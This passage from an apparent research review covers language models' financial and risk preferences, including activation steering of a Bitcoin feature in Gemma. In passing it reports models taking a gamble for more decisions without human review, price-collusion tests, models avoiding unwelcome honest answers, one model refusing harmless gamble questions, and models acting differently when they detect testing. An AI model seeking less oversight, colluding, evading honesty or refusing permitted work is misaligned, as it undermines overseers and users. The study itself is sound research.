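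Part of the reason may be that Wu's list had no stablecoins, which GPT-5.2 chose twice as often as Bitcoin. Their absence can't explain GPT-5.2's many fiat answers, because the list included cash and bank deposits. Those answers may come from the institute's questions about pricing and payments, or from a difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2.

### Attitudes to risk within and between developers

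Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse, but to different degrees. They write that the same menu leads to materially different portfolios depending on which lab's model chooses. Readers can use their estimates to work out what each model would pick from a given menu.

Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 15%, and portfolio B has 12% with 35%. In percentage points, $R_A=15^2+5^2=250$ and $R_B=35^2+12^2=1369$. A chooser is therefore indifferent when

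$$\beta=\frac{12-5}{1369-250}\approx0.0063$$

A model with a smaller $\beta$ prefers the riskier portfolio B. At a temperature of 1, with the label bias removed, the predicted share of B answers is

$$P(B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(7-1119\beta)}}$$

where $\kappa$ is again the number of logits per unit of value. The last two columns of this table are predictions from the published estimates, not recorded choices:

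| Developer | Model | $\beta$ | Preferred | Share choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | B | 75% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | B | 89% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | B | 73% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | B | 60% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | B | 93% |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | B | 95% |
| Google | Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | A | 39% |
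| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | B | 56% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | A | 47% |
| Mistral AI | Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | A | 36% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | B | 77% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.007 | A | 42% |

Buchanan and Foster give $\beta$ to only three decimal places for the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so the shares for those models could be off by about five percentage points.

The models split on this menu, but not by developer. Google, Meta and OpenAI each have models on both sides. Meta's two models differ by 0.0043, more than the 0.0038 between the highest and lowest averages of the five developers with more than one model. Knowing who made a model therefore helps little in choosing a cautious one.

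Even the split between models depends on the prompt. Based on the estimates from the prompt format that used neutral synonyms, all seven models with published weights would prefer B.

The shares in the table don't rank the models by how much they value B, because the models also differ in scale, and so in how decisively they choose. B's advantage over A is equivalent to 3.6 percentage points of return for Qwen3 8B and only 2.0 for Gemma 4, yet Gemma would pick B more often. Similarly, if newer models are more decisive, their Bitcoin share can rise without any change in how much they value Bitcoin.

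### Newer models choose more consistently

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure a model's leaning separately from its consistency. They tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025 on three "litmus tests", tasks in which two goals conflict. In the patience test, the model chooses between money now and more money later. In the efficiency versus equality test, it repeatedly assigns tasks to workers, weighing total output against equal treatment. In the collusion test, several models set prices in the same market and can either compete or keep prices high together.

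Each test produces a litmus score, which measures how the model trades off the two goals, and two other scores that show whether the litmus score is meaningful. The reliability score measures how consistent the model's choices are. For example, a model that chooses $100 today over $120 next year, but $110 next year over $100 today, has no consistent level of patience. The competency score measures how well the model does on the same task, or a very similar one, when it has a single clear goal. An inefficient assignment is evidence that a model favors equality only if the model can find the most efficient assignment when that is its only goal.

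Fish and colleagues found that newer models generally scored higher on both reliability and competency, and that the vast majority of recent models scored high. The litmus score for patience hardly changed across 36 versions of the prompt. This makes comparisons among recent models more meaningful, but those between old and new models harder to interpret. If an old model's choices are partly noise, its shares will tend to be less extreme. Claude 3 Haiku's 41.3% could therefore reflect less consistent choices as well as a weaker preference for Bitcoin, and the institute reported no reliability score that could distinguish the two.

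Models whose litmus scores leaned towards equality also tended to favour the US Democratic Party more in two separate evaluations of political bias. This suggests that a model's leaning can carry over from one task to another. But models from one developer often share training methods, so they aren't fully independent cases.

In a separate purchasing task, Fish and colleagues gave each model 100 rounds to find the best way to spend a budget on products whose effectiveness it didn't know, and told it to explore thoroughly. They measured how often a model tried a new purchase plan instead of repeating an old one. On the medium and hard versions, OpenAI's o3-mini explored less than its successor o4-mini, which explored less than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The exploration rate had no clear relationship with how well a model did, so Fish and colleagues consider the difference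 between generations a change in tendency rather than ability. However, the two models that explored least are also the only "mini" models in the comparison, so part of the difference may come from size.

### Why differences between developers are hard to explain

The Bitcoin Policy Institute suggests that training data and alignment methods shape the models' choices of money more than architecture does. Wu suggests that the Claude models may behave alike because they share a training lineage. Both ideas are plausible, but the studies can't test them because neither varied the training.

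Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to check their estimator. The versions shared their original training data and architecture, yet ended up further apart in $\beta$ than the averages of the five developers above. Training took less than an hour for the more cautious version and about two and a half hours for the other. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can therefore create differences of this size on its own. This doesn't show that it caused the differences between developers, who don't usually train a model towards a chosen $\beta$.

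Other differences come from how the researchers ran the comparison. For example, the institute keeps unclassified answers, such as refusals, in the total, which lowers a model's Bitcoin share. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had chosen Bitcoin in 80% of its classified answers, its recorded share would be about 50%. Missing answers may also come from technical failures rather than from the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave Wu a usable ranking in 37 of 50 trials of the experiment with names and attributes, but the 13 failures were 12 empty responses from the service and one dropped connection.

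Default reasoning settings matter too. In Buchanan and Foster's test of four small models, reasoning before the answer changed the estimates of risk aversion as well as the label bias, and not always in the same direction:

| Model | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

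Mistral's model was the most cautious of the four before reasoning, and Google's was the most cautious afterwards. Llama would also switch from A to B on the menu above. Testing one developer's model with reasoning and another's without it therefore mixes the effects of developer and reasoning.

A developer's average also depends on which of its models the researcher includes. In the institute's results, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku average 62%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 average about 90%. If one developer's average includes more old or small models than another's, part of the gap may reflect the models' age and size.

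The institute's only judge was an Anthropic model, which may interpret ambiguous replies from Claude differently from those written in another model's style. Any resulting errors could easily produce the four-point gap between Google and xAI, but they would have to be very large to produce the 42-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would match models by size and release date and include several from each developer. It would treat each model, rather than each answer, as one observation. Every model would answer the same questions with and without reasoning, in several formats and frames. The researchers would report refusals and service failures separately, and at least two judges from developers outside the comparison would classify the open-ended answers.

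They would also need to record the exact version of each model. Buchanan and Foster reached Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite through an address ending in "latest", which lets Google change the model behind it. Anyone who repeats the experiment through that address may be testing a different model.

To find the cause of a difference, researchers could test models whose weights are available from before and after post-training. If the earlier version already gives Bitcoin a higher probability than the alternatives, the leaning probably comes from the training text. If the leaning appears only afterwards, post-training is the more likely cause. This wouldn't work for Claude or GPT-5.2, because their developers haven't published the weights.

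All four flagships in the institute's original study now have successors. Rethink Priorities' study of gambles, for example, used Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The older results are a poor guide to what the newer models would choose, since Bitcoin's share fell by 15 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 alone.

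## Does a model's choice show that it has a preference?

Consistent choices are enough to show that a model has a preference in the operational sense. Whether they show anything more depends on what a preference is, which economists and philosophers disputed long before language models existed. The dispute matters most when a prompt assigns the model a role, as the Bitcoin Policy Institute's prompt did, because the choice may then reflect the character's preferences rather than the model's.

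### Preference as a pattern of choice

Samuelson proposed revealed preference to explain what consumers buy without relying on their satisfaction, which nobody can observe. On the strictest reading of his approach, a preference is just a consistent pattern of choice. Consistency requires that someone who picks $x$ when $y$ is available never picks $y$ when $x$ is available. A stronger version of this condition also rules out longer cycles, so a single ranking can summarise all the choices.

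*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) similarly treats a model's preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. The study had 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they picked, so that each choice had a consequence. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles in their preferences. On Samuelson's view, a preference is just a pattern of choices, so it makes no sense to ask whether the models really prefer those tasks.

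This view suits language models well because researchers can apply it without first deciding whether the models have feelings. But it doesn't specify when two choices count as the same, which matters when a prompt assigns a role. Wu's nine models usually ranked a Treasury bill above Bitcoin as reliable money, but always ranked Bitcoin above the Treasury bill for an autonomous agent. If these are the same choice, the rankings contradict each other and the models have no preference between the two. If the frame is part of the option, so that "Bitcoin for an agent" differs from "Bitcoin as money", there is no contradiction. But a researcher could explain away any inconsistency this way, because two prompts always differ in some respect. The choices can't show which differences matter, so researchers have to decide that before testing for consistency.

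### What a choice leaves open

The economist Amartya Sen objected that a chooser may be following a norm. In one of his examples, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket because taking it would be rude, but takes an apple when there are two. The guest likes apples and has good manners both times, but the choices look inconsistent because the extra apple changes whether the guest takes one.

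The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as an overall ranking of the options by everything that matters to the chooser. He argues that a preference leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs about what the options are. Romeo, for example, kills himself because he believes that Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her, since he doesn't know that he could have one.

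The savings scenario has the same problem. Suppose a bank deposit will be worth 100 units, or nothing if the bank freezes the account, and Bitcoin will be worth 85 on average. One chooser cares only about the average amount of money and thinks there is a 20% chance of a freeze. The deposit is then worth 80 on average, so this chooser picks Bitcoin. Another thinks the chance is 5%, which makes the deposit worth 95 on average, but likes Bitcoin enough to value it at 20 units extra, or 105. This chooser also picks Bitcoin.

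Suppose one model turns down a deposit because it expects the bank to freeze an agent's account, and another turns it down for a reason unrelated to freezing. If the prompt adds that the bank never freezes an agent's account, the first model switches to the deposit and the second doesn't. A researcher who never varies that fact can't tell the two models apart. Philosophers dispute whether a model has beliefs at all, but the same ambiguity arises with any information about banks that it picked up in training.

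An assigned role also adds norms. A model that obeys the institute's system prompt resembles the polite guest, because its choice reflects the rules of the situation as well as what it would otherwise pick.

### Do coherent choices reveal values?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that the choices of large models are too consistent with one another to be just a collection of repeated opinions. Besides the low rate of cycles, they found that larger models value a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible outcomes, even when the prompt gives no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average utility of each individual Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

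They also tested whether models value some situations as a means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to either of two final ones, with different probabilities. In larger models, the value placed on a starting situation more closely matched the value placed on the final situations it was likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. They conclude that training has unintentionally given models value systems.

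These results make it less likely that a model is simply repeating text it was trained on, since few texts state how good a 70% chance of some outcome is. But a model could produce the same results by working out what a sensible person would prefer. Such a person avoids preferences that form a cycle, weighs outcomes by their probability and values useful steps towards a goal.

In another part of the same study, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B simulate more than 30 politicians and party averages. They calculated utilities for each over 150 policies and placed them on one map with the models' own utilities. The map had a clear division between left and right. It is implausible that Llama holds more than 30 political value systems. If the method can recover coherent values from a role that a model is playing, coherence alone doesn't show that the values are the model's own.

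Mazeika and colleagues could reply that a model's default answers are special because the model gives them without being assigned a role, and because most users encounter them. This is a reasonable defence of their main results, but it doesn't apply to the savings scenario, where the researchers assigned the model a role.

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state with the ones that guide their choices in specific situations. It finds that minor changes in context can substantially alter the preference a model expresses. The paper suggests that systematic departures from stated principles in future models could be evidence of intentional states. But a model that plays different roles in different contexts would also depart from its stated principles systematically, so researchers would first have to rule out role-play.

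Wu's operational definition of preference avoids these disputes and still applies when a model is assigned a role. The models prefer Bitcoin in the agent frame, but this result supports few conclusions beyond the test. Wu nevertheless presents the audit as a step towards due diligence on "what an agent actually prefers", which suggests a trait that the agent keeps across tasks. By Wu's definition, the audit shows only what the agent picks in the frames tested.

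### Rival explanations of a steady choice

Suppose a model picks Bitcoin for an agent's savings every time. At least four processes could produce this without any attachment to Bitcoin, and each makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | How the choice arises | What a researcher would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The training text often recommends the option | A model trained without those recommendations chooses differently |
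| Compliance | The option does best on the criteria in the prompt | The choice changes with the criteria while the role stays the same |
| Role-play | The model writes what such a character would choose | The choice changes with the character while the criteria stay the same |
| Calculation | The option comes out ahead on the numbers given | The choice reverses where the numbers do, and a tie leaves no steady choice |
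| Preference for the option itself | The model favours the option beyond what the prompt supports | The choice survives all these changes, up to some cost |

The existing experiments test only some of these predictions. The institute gave models the same role and criteria throughout, so its results can't separate role-play from compliance. Wu's agent frame left out the institute's list of criteria and Bitcoin still came out near the top, but a model given that role may supply similar criteria itself. A better test would make the role and the criteria conflict, for instance by telling a model acting as an independent agent to judge only by deposit insurance and the ability to reverse a fraudulent payment. If the model still chose Bitcoin, compliance with the criteria couldn't be the reason.

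Repetition is harder to test because few researchers can retrain a large model. Wu's invented "Bitstone" ranked close to Bitcoin, which is evidence that the model wasn't just repeating opinions about the name "Bitcoin", though it may still have been repeating opinions about scarce, decentralised assets. Calculation is the least likely explanation for the choice of money, since the scenarios gave no returns or probabilities to calculate with. Calculation explains much more of the results on gambles. When one portfolio is better on both return and risk, as in some of Buchanan and Foster's menus, a model can choose correctly without any attitude to risk.

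Several of these processes can operate together, and some are compatible with a preference. People get many of their tastes from what others say, and those tastes are still preferences. Repetition is a rival explanation only if the model reproduces the recommendation and nothing else about its behaviour suggests a preference. If the model also gave up something to get Bitcoin, and changed its choice when given relevant new information, it would be reasonable to call the choice a preference regardless of its origin.

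### Choosing what other people like

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how easily a report of other people's choices can affect a model's own. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, so the models couldn't have read any opinions about them. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that the currencies were objectively equal and exchanged one for one, but that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas and so on. Another version of the prompt reversed the currencies. Each model answered each version in 100 separate conversations.

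The model then chose between a sure amount and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. At the official exchange rate, the lottery was always worth 10. The sure amount was 10, 8 or 5 units of one of the currencies. In 37.5% of the conversations, the model took the sure 10 when it was in the popular currency but not when it was in the other. It did the same in 17.0% of the conversations when the sure amount was 5, half the value of the lottery.

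The first result isn't necessarily a mistake. Money is useful because other people accept it, so their liking for a currency is a good reason to hold it. Suppose a Tenit is worth $q$ Tanas to the chooser. The lottery is then worth $5q+5$ Tanas on average, and a sure amount of $S$ Tenits is worth $Sq$. The sure amount is better if

$$Sq>5q+5, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{5}{S-5}\quad\text{for } S>5$$

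For 10 Tenits, any value of $q$ above 1 is enough. For 8 Tenits, $q$ must be above 1.67, but the choices described in the prompt show only that people value a Tenit at 1.09 Tanas or more. For 5 Tenits, the condition becomes $0>5$, which no value of $q$ can satisfy. Only a chooser who disliked risk and thought Tanas almost worthless could sensibly take the 5 Tenits. The 17.0% therefore looks like copying that left the model worse off, though it also means the models copied less when they had more to lose by it.

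In a second experiment, the reported choices contained no information about which currency people liked. The prompt stated that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which anyone would do if the currencies were equal. The models still favoured Tenits, and GPT-4o always inferred in its written replies that people preferred them. The effect was 0.72 standard deviations. Yechiam and Tarabeih compare this with 0.82 in the first experiment, although elsewhere they report 0.61 for that experiment. By either figure, the uninformative choices had about as large an effect as the informative ones.

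They interpret this as copying without logical inference. However, the prompt still included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently". A reader who sees that statement followed by four examples of people choosing Tenits could reasonably take the writer to mean that Tenits are more popular, so the experiment would be more convincing without the statement.

The researchers also tested loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. They described to each model an experiment in which people could accept or reject coin tosses that paid $6 or lost between $2 and $7, and then offered the model the same tosses. From its answers they calculated $\lambda$, the weight of a loss relative to a gain. Qwen's average $\lambda$ was 1.74 when the people in the description were loss-averse and about 0.93 when they favoured gains. GPT-4o's averages were about 1.24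 and 1.07. Whether the description mentioned 10,583 people or 43 made no significant difference, so the reliability of the evidence does not seem to have affected the models' choices.

In the last experiments, the models read published research on loss aversion before choosing. GPT-4o's $\lambda$ was 1.79 after the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion, and 1.04 after one, co-written by Yechiam, that found almost none. Without a paper it was 1.09. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on human biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. But their prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that behaved like the people in the paper may have been following that instruction rather than copying them, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

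Both models are old, and newer ones may be harder to influence. The invented currencies still show that a model can consistently choose something it had no earlier preference for, if the prompt reports what people like. Training text contains many such reports about Bitcoin. These may have influenced models in a similar way, but an experiment on prompts can't show that they did.

### A Bitcoin feature inside Gemma

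Behaviour alone may never separate these explanations, so Wu also looked inside Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. As the model reads a prompt, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that rewrites this list in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features respond to a recognisable topic.

Wu searched 16,384 features in layer 16 with 60 prompts about Bitcoin, other cryptocurrencies, traditional finance and unrelated subjects. One of them, feature 11887, was active on 73% of the Bitcoin prompts and had an average activity of zero in the other three groups. In a test with 95 new prompts, it was active on all 45 about Bitcoin and weakly active on three of the other 50.

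To test whether the feature could affect choices, Wu added its direction to the model's internal activity:

$$h'=h+s\,d$$

Here $h$ is the activity in layer 16, $d$ is the feature's direction, and $s$ is the strength of the push. A positive $s$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. In comparisons between Bitcoin and seven other assets, Gemma favoured Bitcoin twice without a push, seven times with $s=400$ and never with $s=-400$. The model still gave properly formatted answers to five unrelated ranking tasks with $s=400$, but to only two of them with $s=770$.

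Wu then applied the same two pushes while Gemma built portfolios for the 324 fictional investors:

| Average share of the portfolio | No push | Amplified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 8.47% | 13.69% | 3.90% |
| Other crypto | 13.86% | 9.92% | 12.29% |
| All crypto | 22.33% | 23.61% | 16.19% |

Amplification raised Bitcoin's share for 182 investors, lowered it for 14 and left it unchanged for 128. About three-quarters of the average gain came from other crypto. Suppression lowered Bitcoin's share for 162 investors and raised it for two, but it also lowered the share of other crypto.

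Random controls are essential here because layer 16 is easy to disturb. When Wu injected 200 random directions at high strength, more than 80% of them changed Bitcoin's rank. But feature 11887 moved the comparisons between assets further than any of 320 random controls, and the portfolio shares further than any of 50 random features. If it were no different from those 50 features, it would have the largest effect on the shares about 2% of the time by chance. The effect on portfolios is therefore probably specific to this feature, at least in this model.

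Other sizes of Gemma 3 also had a feature that responded to Bitcoin, but pushing it didn't always work. The table compares each with 50 random features from the same model, at a strength of 150:

| Model | Shift towards Bitcoin, in logits | Random features it beat |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.95 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.20 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.37 | 100% |

The 12B model could represent Bitcoin as a distinct topic, but steering with that feature had little more effect than steering with random features. The same steering strength can disturb one model more than another, and Wu didn't measure how much it disturbed the 12B model, so the shifts are hard to compare between models. That doesn't explain the weak result against random features, which were tested in the same model.

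### Why moving a choice doesn't explain it

Wu's experiment shows that pushing Gemma's activations along this direction is enough to change its choices. As Wu acknowledges, it doesn't show that Gemma uses the feature without this intervention. Similarly, turning a clock's hands with a finger changes the time it shows, but that isn't how the clock keeps time.

Suppressing the feature doesn't close this gap, because a push of $-400$ is different from switching the feature off. To switch it off, a researcher would subtract only the activity that the feature has on that prompt:

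$$h'=h-a(h)\,d$$

where $a(h)$ is that activity. If $a(h)$ is zero, nothing changes. Subtracting 400 instead could put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. If switching off the feature's own activity lowered Bitcoin's share, that would be much better evidence that the feature normally contributes to the choice. Wu did test whether the push worked by way of the feature and found that it acted on the layer's activity directly.

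There are also reasons to doubt that the feature represents a liking for Bitcoin. It responds to text about Bitcoin whether the text is favourable or not, so it seems to represent the topic. Wu also found the direction that distinguishes advice to buy Bitcoin from advice to avoid it, and this was almost perpendicular to the feature's direction. Amplifying the feature moved Gemma away from Bitcoin as an investment by 0.43 logits, which a stronger liking for Bitcoin should not do. It also moved Gemma away from Bitcoin by 0.60 in a crisis, but towards it by 1.96 for reliable money and 0.40 for an autonomous agent.

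In another test, Wu removed all the names and described the instruments only by their properties. Amplification moved Gemma towards the Bitcoin-like instrument in all nine comparisons, so the effect doesn't depend on the word "Bitcoin". But Gemma still favoured the traditional instrument every time, by an average of 5.90 logits, compared with 7.45 without amplification. In a two-option choice at a temperature of 1, this would raise the probability of the Bitcoin-like instrument from about 0.06% to 0.27%.

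Wu also looked for a circuit, a set of connected parts, that Gemma uses specifically for decisions about money. Five different searches found none. The parts that determined the choice between answers "A" and "B" in questions about money did the same in questions about products and the environment. In the 4B model, one component seemed specific to a financial rule, but the result didn't replicate on new prompts. The searches may have missed a circuit, but they suggest that Gemma compares kinds of money with the same general mechanism it uses for other comparisons.

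Wu got the best evidence about normal operation with a different method, tracing the computation through a more interpretable stand-in for Gemma. In five of six prompts, features linked to Bitcoin and to gold became active before the answer, although the prompt had named neither. Removing a feature linked to one asset lowered that asset's logit much more than removing a random feature did. This suggests that the model represents possible answers and then compares them. However, Wu tested only a few prompts on one stand-in, and couldn't connect these features to feature 11887.

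Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple formula to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and its predictions were more accurate for larger models. The activity therefore contains information about utility. To show that models use this information to choose, the researchers would have to change it and find that the models' choices change too.

### Are installed attitudes preferences?

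Researchers can remove the doubt about where an attitude came from by installing it themselves. Buchanan and Foster did this with the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they used to check their estimator. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how far apart the logits of "A" and "B" should be for an investor with risk aversion $\beta^*$:

$$\Delta z^*=\kappa\,(\Delta\mu-\beta^*\Delta R)$$

Training adjusted the model's weights to bring the actual gap closer to this target. Other terms in the loss penalised the model for favouring a label, giving an answer that wasn't one of the options, or changing its odds between the first two options when a useless third was added.

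The effect was large. In the earlier choice between portfolio A, with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 15%, and portfolio B, with 12% and 35%, the published estimates predict that the original model would pick the riskier B 47% of the time. The version trained to be almost indifferent to risk would pick it 99.9% of the time, and the more cautious version about 80%. Even the more cautious version therefore takes more risk than the original model did in the same prompt format.

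The trained models also chose more coherently in some respects. On identical portfolios, where a score of 1 means that labels have no effect, the original model scored 0.836 and the trained versions 0.994 and 0.987. But an earlier version, trained without most of the extra penalties, also reached the target attitude to risk of $\beta^*=0.0001$, although it scored only 0.606 on identical portfolios and 0.355 on ignoring a useless option. A model can therefore have a precisely measurable attitude to risk and still be easily swayed by irrelevant details.

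The fact that somebody else chose an installed attitude is a poor reason to deny that it is the model's own preference. A model's default attitudes also come from training, even if nobody intended them. People don't choose their upbringing either, and someone who learned caution from her parents is still cautious. An installed attitude also differs from an assigned role, because the trained model keeps the attitude when the prompt contains no instruction about risk.

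A better objection is that training may have taught the model very little. It learned to turn four numbers into a preference for one of two letters, which looks like calculation. But calculation can't be the whole explanation, because arithmetic doesn't determine how much risk is worth accepting for a higher return. That depends on $\beta$, which differs between the two versions of the model, just as two investors can use the same formula with different tolerances for risk.

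How far the attitude extends matters more. Buchanan and Foster tested the trained versions only on pairs of portfolios described by a return and a standard deviation. Mazeika and colleagues report that when they changed a model's utilities to match those of a simulated citizen assembly, the change carried over to new scenarios. A similar test for Llama would describe risky choices in words, such as whether to insure a house or take a job with uncertain pay. If the version trained to be cautious also chose more cautiously in these scenarios, the training would have changed how it treats risk. If the two versions differed only on portfolios, they would have learned different answers to one kind of question.

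## Do choices in scenarios predict what agents do with resources?

The Bitcoin Policy Institute and Wu both studied only models' answers and did not give agents funds to spend. Evidence on whether such answers predict behaviour has to come from related work: tests that change the stakes or setting of a choice, deployed trading agents, and records of payments made by software.

### What could be at stake for a model?

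Economists distrust unpaid answers, because people who only imagine a gamble can answer as the person they would like to be without risking any money. Experiments cited in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* found that most people are considerably more cautious when real money is at stake. Economists therefore try to make experiments incentive-compatible, meaning participants do best by choosing what they really want. One way is to play out one of each participant's choices and pay them the result.

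Paying a model doesn't have the same effect. The Rethink Priorities researchers point out that AI agents can't currently buy themselves computing power and don't need money to keep running.

Work is one possible substitute for resources. *AI Revealed Preferences* required models to do whatever they chose, such as 10 or 20 items of the same task. They picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, even when both required the same length of output. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The choices had a real consequence, but it is unknown whether tedious work is a burden to a model. All three forced-choice experiments required the work, so they can't show whether the models would have chosen differently if they hadn't had to do it.

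A stake could also be a change to the model's own resources or behaviour, or the money of the person it works for. To predict what an agent will do, a researcher only needs to know whether its choices change when the consequences become real, not whether the model cares about them.

### Changing who gains and what the tokens bring

Rethink Priorities tested consistency by offering models the same gamble, an equal chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and changing who received the tokens. The table gives the certainty equivalents of nine models. A risk-neutral model scores 9.5 or 10.5, depending on how it breaks a tie. The last column shows how far each model's certainty equivalent falls from the first column when the tokens go to a human and are worth $10 each.

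| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI | Fall when a human gets money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 | 1.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | none |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 | 0.53 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 | 1.42 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 | 1.12 |
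| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 | – |

Opus 5, Kimi and GLM were clearly more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. Opus 5 and Kimi gave up about a fifth of the gamble's average value to avoid the risk. The researchers suggest that models whose choices depend on the recipient represent people as more risk-averse than AI systems, which would be reasonable.

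They count Llama among the models that distinguish recipients, but Llama may have changed only how it breaks a tie. The only sure amount offered between 9.58 and 10.44 is 10, which equals the gamble's average payoff.

In other versions, more tokens brought the recipient more GPU cores, or steered its future responses more strongly towards helpful behaviour. Attaching a consequence reliably changed choices in 20 of 42 usable comparisons, and in 18 of those the model became more cautious, choosing the sure amount more often. Opus 5's choices changed with both GPU cores and steering, whether the recipient was itself or another AI. Gemini's choices changed only with money for a human, and GPT-5.6's did not change with any consequence. Where GPU cores and steering had clearly different effects, steering produced more caution, perhaps because it would change the model itself rather than its resources.

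Larger sums of imaginary money also made the newer models more cautious. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the share of that value that Sonnet 5 would give up for a guaranteed payment grew from about 10% to 24%. For Opus 5 and Gemini, it grew from about 5% to 15%. Llama and Qwen stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at all stakes. A manager who tested Sonnet 5 with a small account would therefore be poorly placed to predict how it would handle a large one.

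None of these tests transferred any tokens, dollars or GPU cores, and the researchers didn't try to convince the models that they would. The results show how models react to described stakes. People react differently to described and real stakes, and these tests can't show whether models do too.

### From bare gambles to realistic situations

The researchers also put the gambles into 13 short stories, or vignettes. In one, the model manages a teachers' pension fund and chooses between a fund with a steady return, such as 5.5% a year, and one that returns 12% or 2% with equal probability. In another, it chooses how many of its decisions it may make without human review.

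Most models treated nearly every vignette as an expected-value calculation. In the vignette about human review, GPT-5.6 and Gemini calculated that the gamble would allow an average of 45 independent decisions in 100, more than the guaranteed 34, and took it. Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 over the same gamble. It wrote that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors. A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice, but Opus 5's caution wasn't limited to this vignette, since it was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13.

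To see what the stories added, the researchers first measured how each model handled gambles of various sizes and spreads without a story, then used this baseline to predict its choices in the token game and the vignettes. The baseline predicted Opus 5's choices in all eight versions of the token game to within 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Opus 5 was more cautious than predicted in nine of the 13 vignettes. Testing it only on tokens, even with GPU cores or money attached, would not have revealed this extra caution.

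For GPT-5.6, Gemini and DeepSeek, the baseline failed in only one vignette, the pension fund, where all three were more cautious than it predicted. This exception matters for predicting how models handle money, because it is the only vignette about investing. The researchers suggest that the models were more cautious because they have read a lot of specific advice on investing, and because a duty to pensioners makes a bad outcome worse than it looks from the numbers alone.

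Older models were harder to predict. The story shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 of the 21 token games and vignettes and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13, but it shifted their successors' choices only in the pension vignette.

Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers left out of these comparisons, refused every time when the tokens were for itself, even though the tokens couldn't buy anything. It refused 69% of the time when they were for a human and least often when they were for another AI. In the vignettes, it refused 70% of the questions about AI systems and 33% of those about human affairs. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, given the same prompts, never refused. Opus 5.5's refusals came from a safety filter, and their rate changed sharply with the order of the options, so they are weak evidence about its attitude to risk. They still matter for prediction, because an agent that stops halfway through a purchase also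 affects what happens to the money.

The researchers warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what models do when they act more agentically, over many steps. They leave it to future work to test whether a model's risk profile predicts behaviour such as cheating on a task or breaking safety rules. They add that answers to hypothetical questions may be especially unreliable when a model can tell it is being tested.

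### Menus against play

Fitted values can predict a model's answers very well without predicting its other behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' pairwise choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, but the paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap".

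Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested prediction across different kinds of task. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen choice instruments, most of them established tests from economics and psychology, such as dividing money with someone or paying to retire carbon permits. The same models also played three games with a scripted partner whose rule they knew:

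- In the public goods game, each token a player contributes earns the pair more than one token but returns less than one to the contributor.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose much of their money if they contribute too little together.
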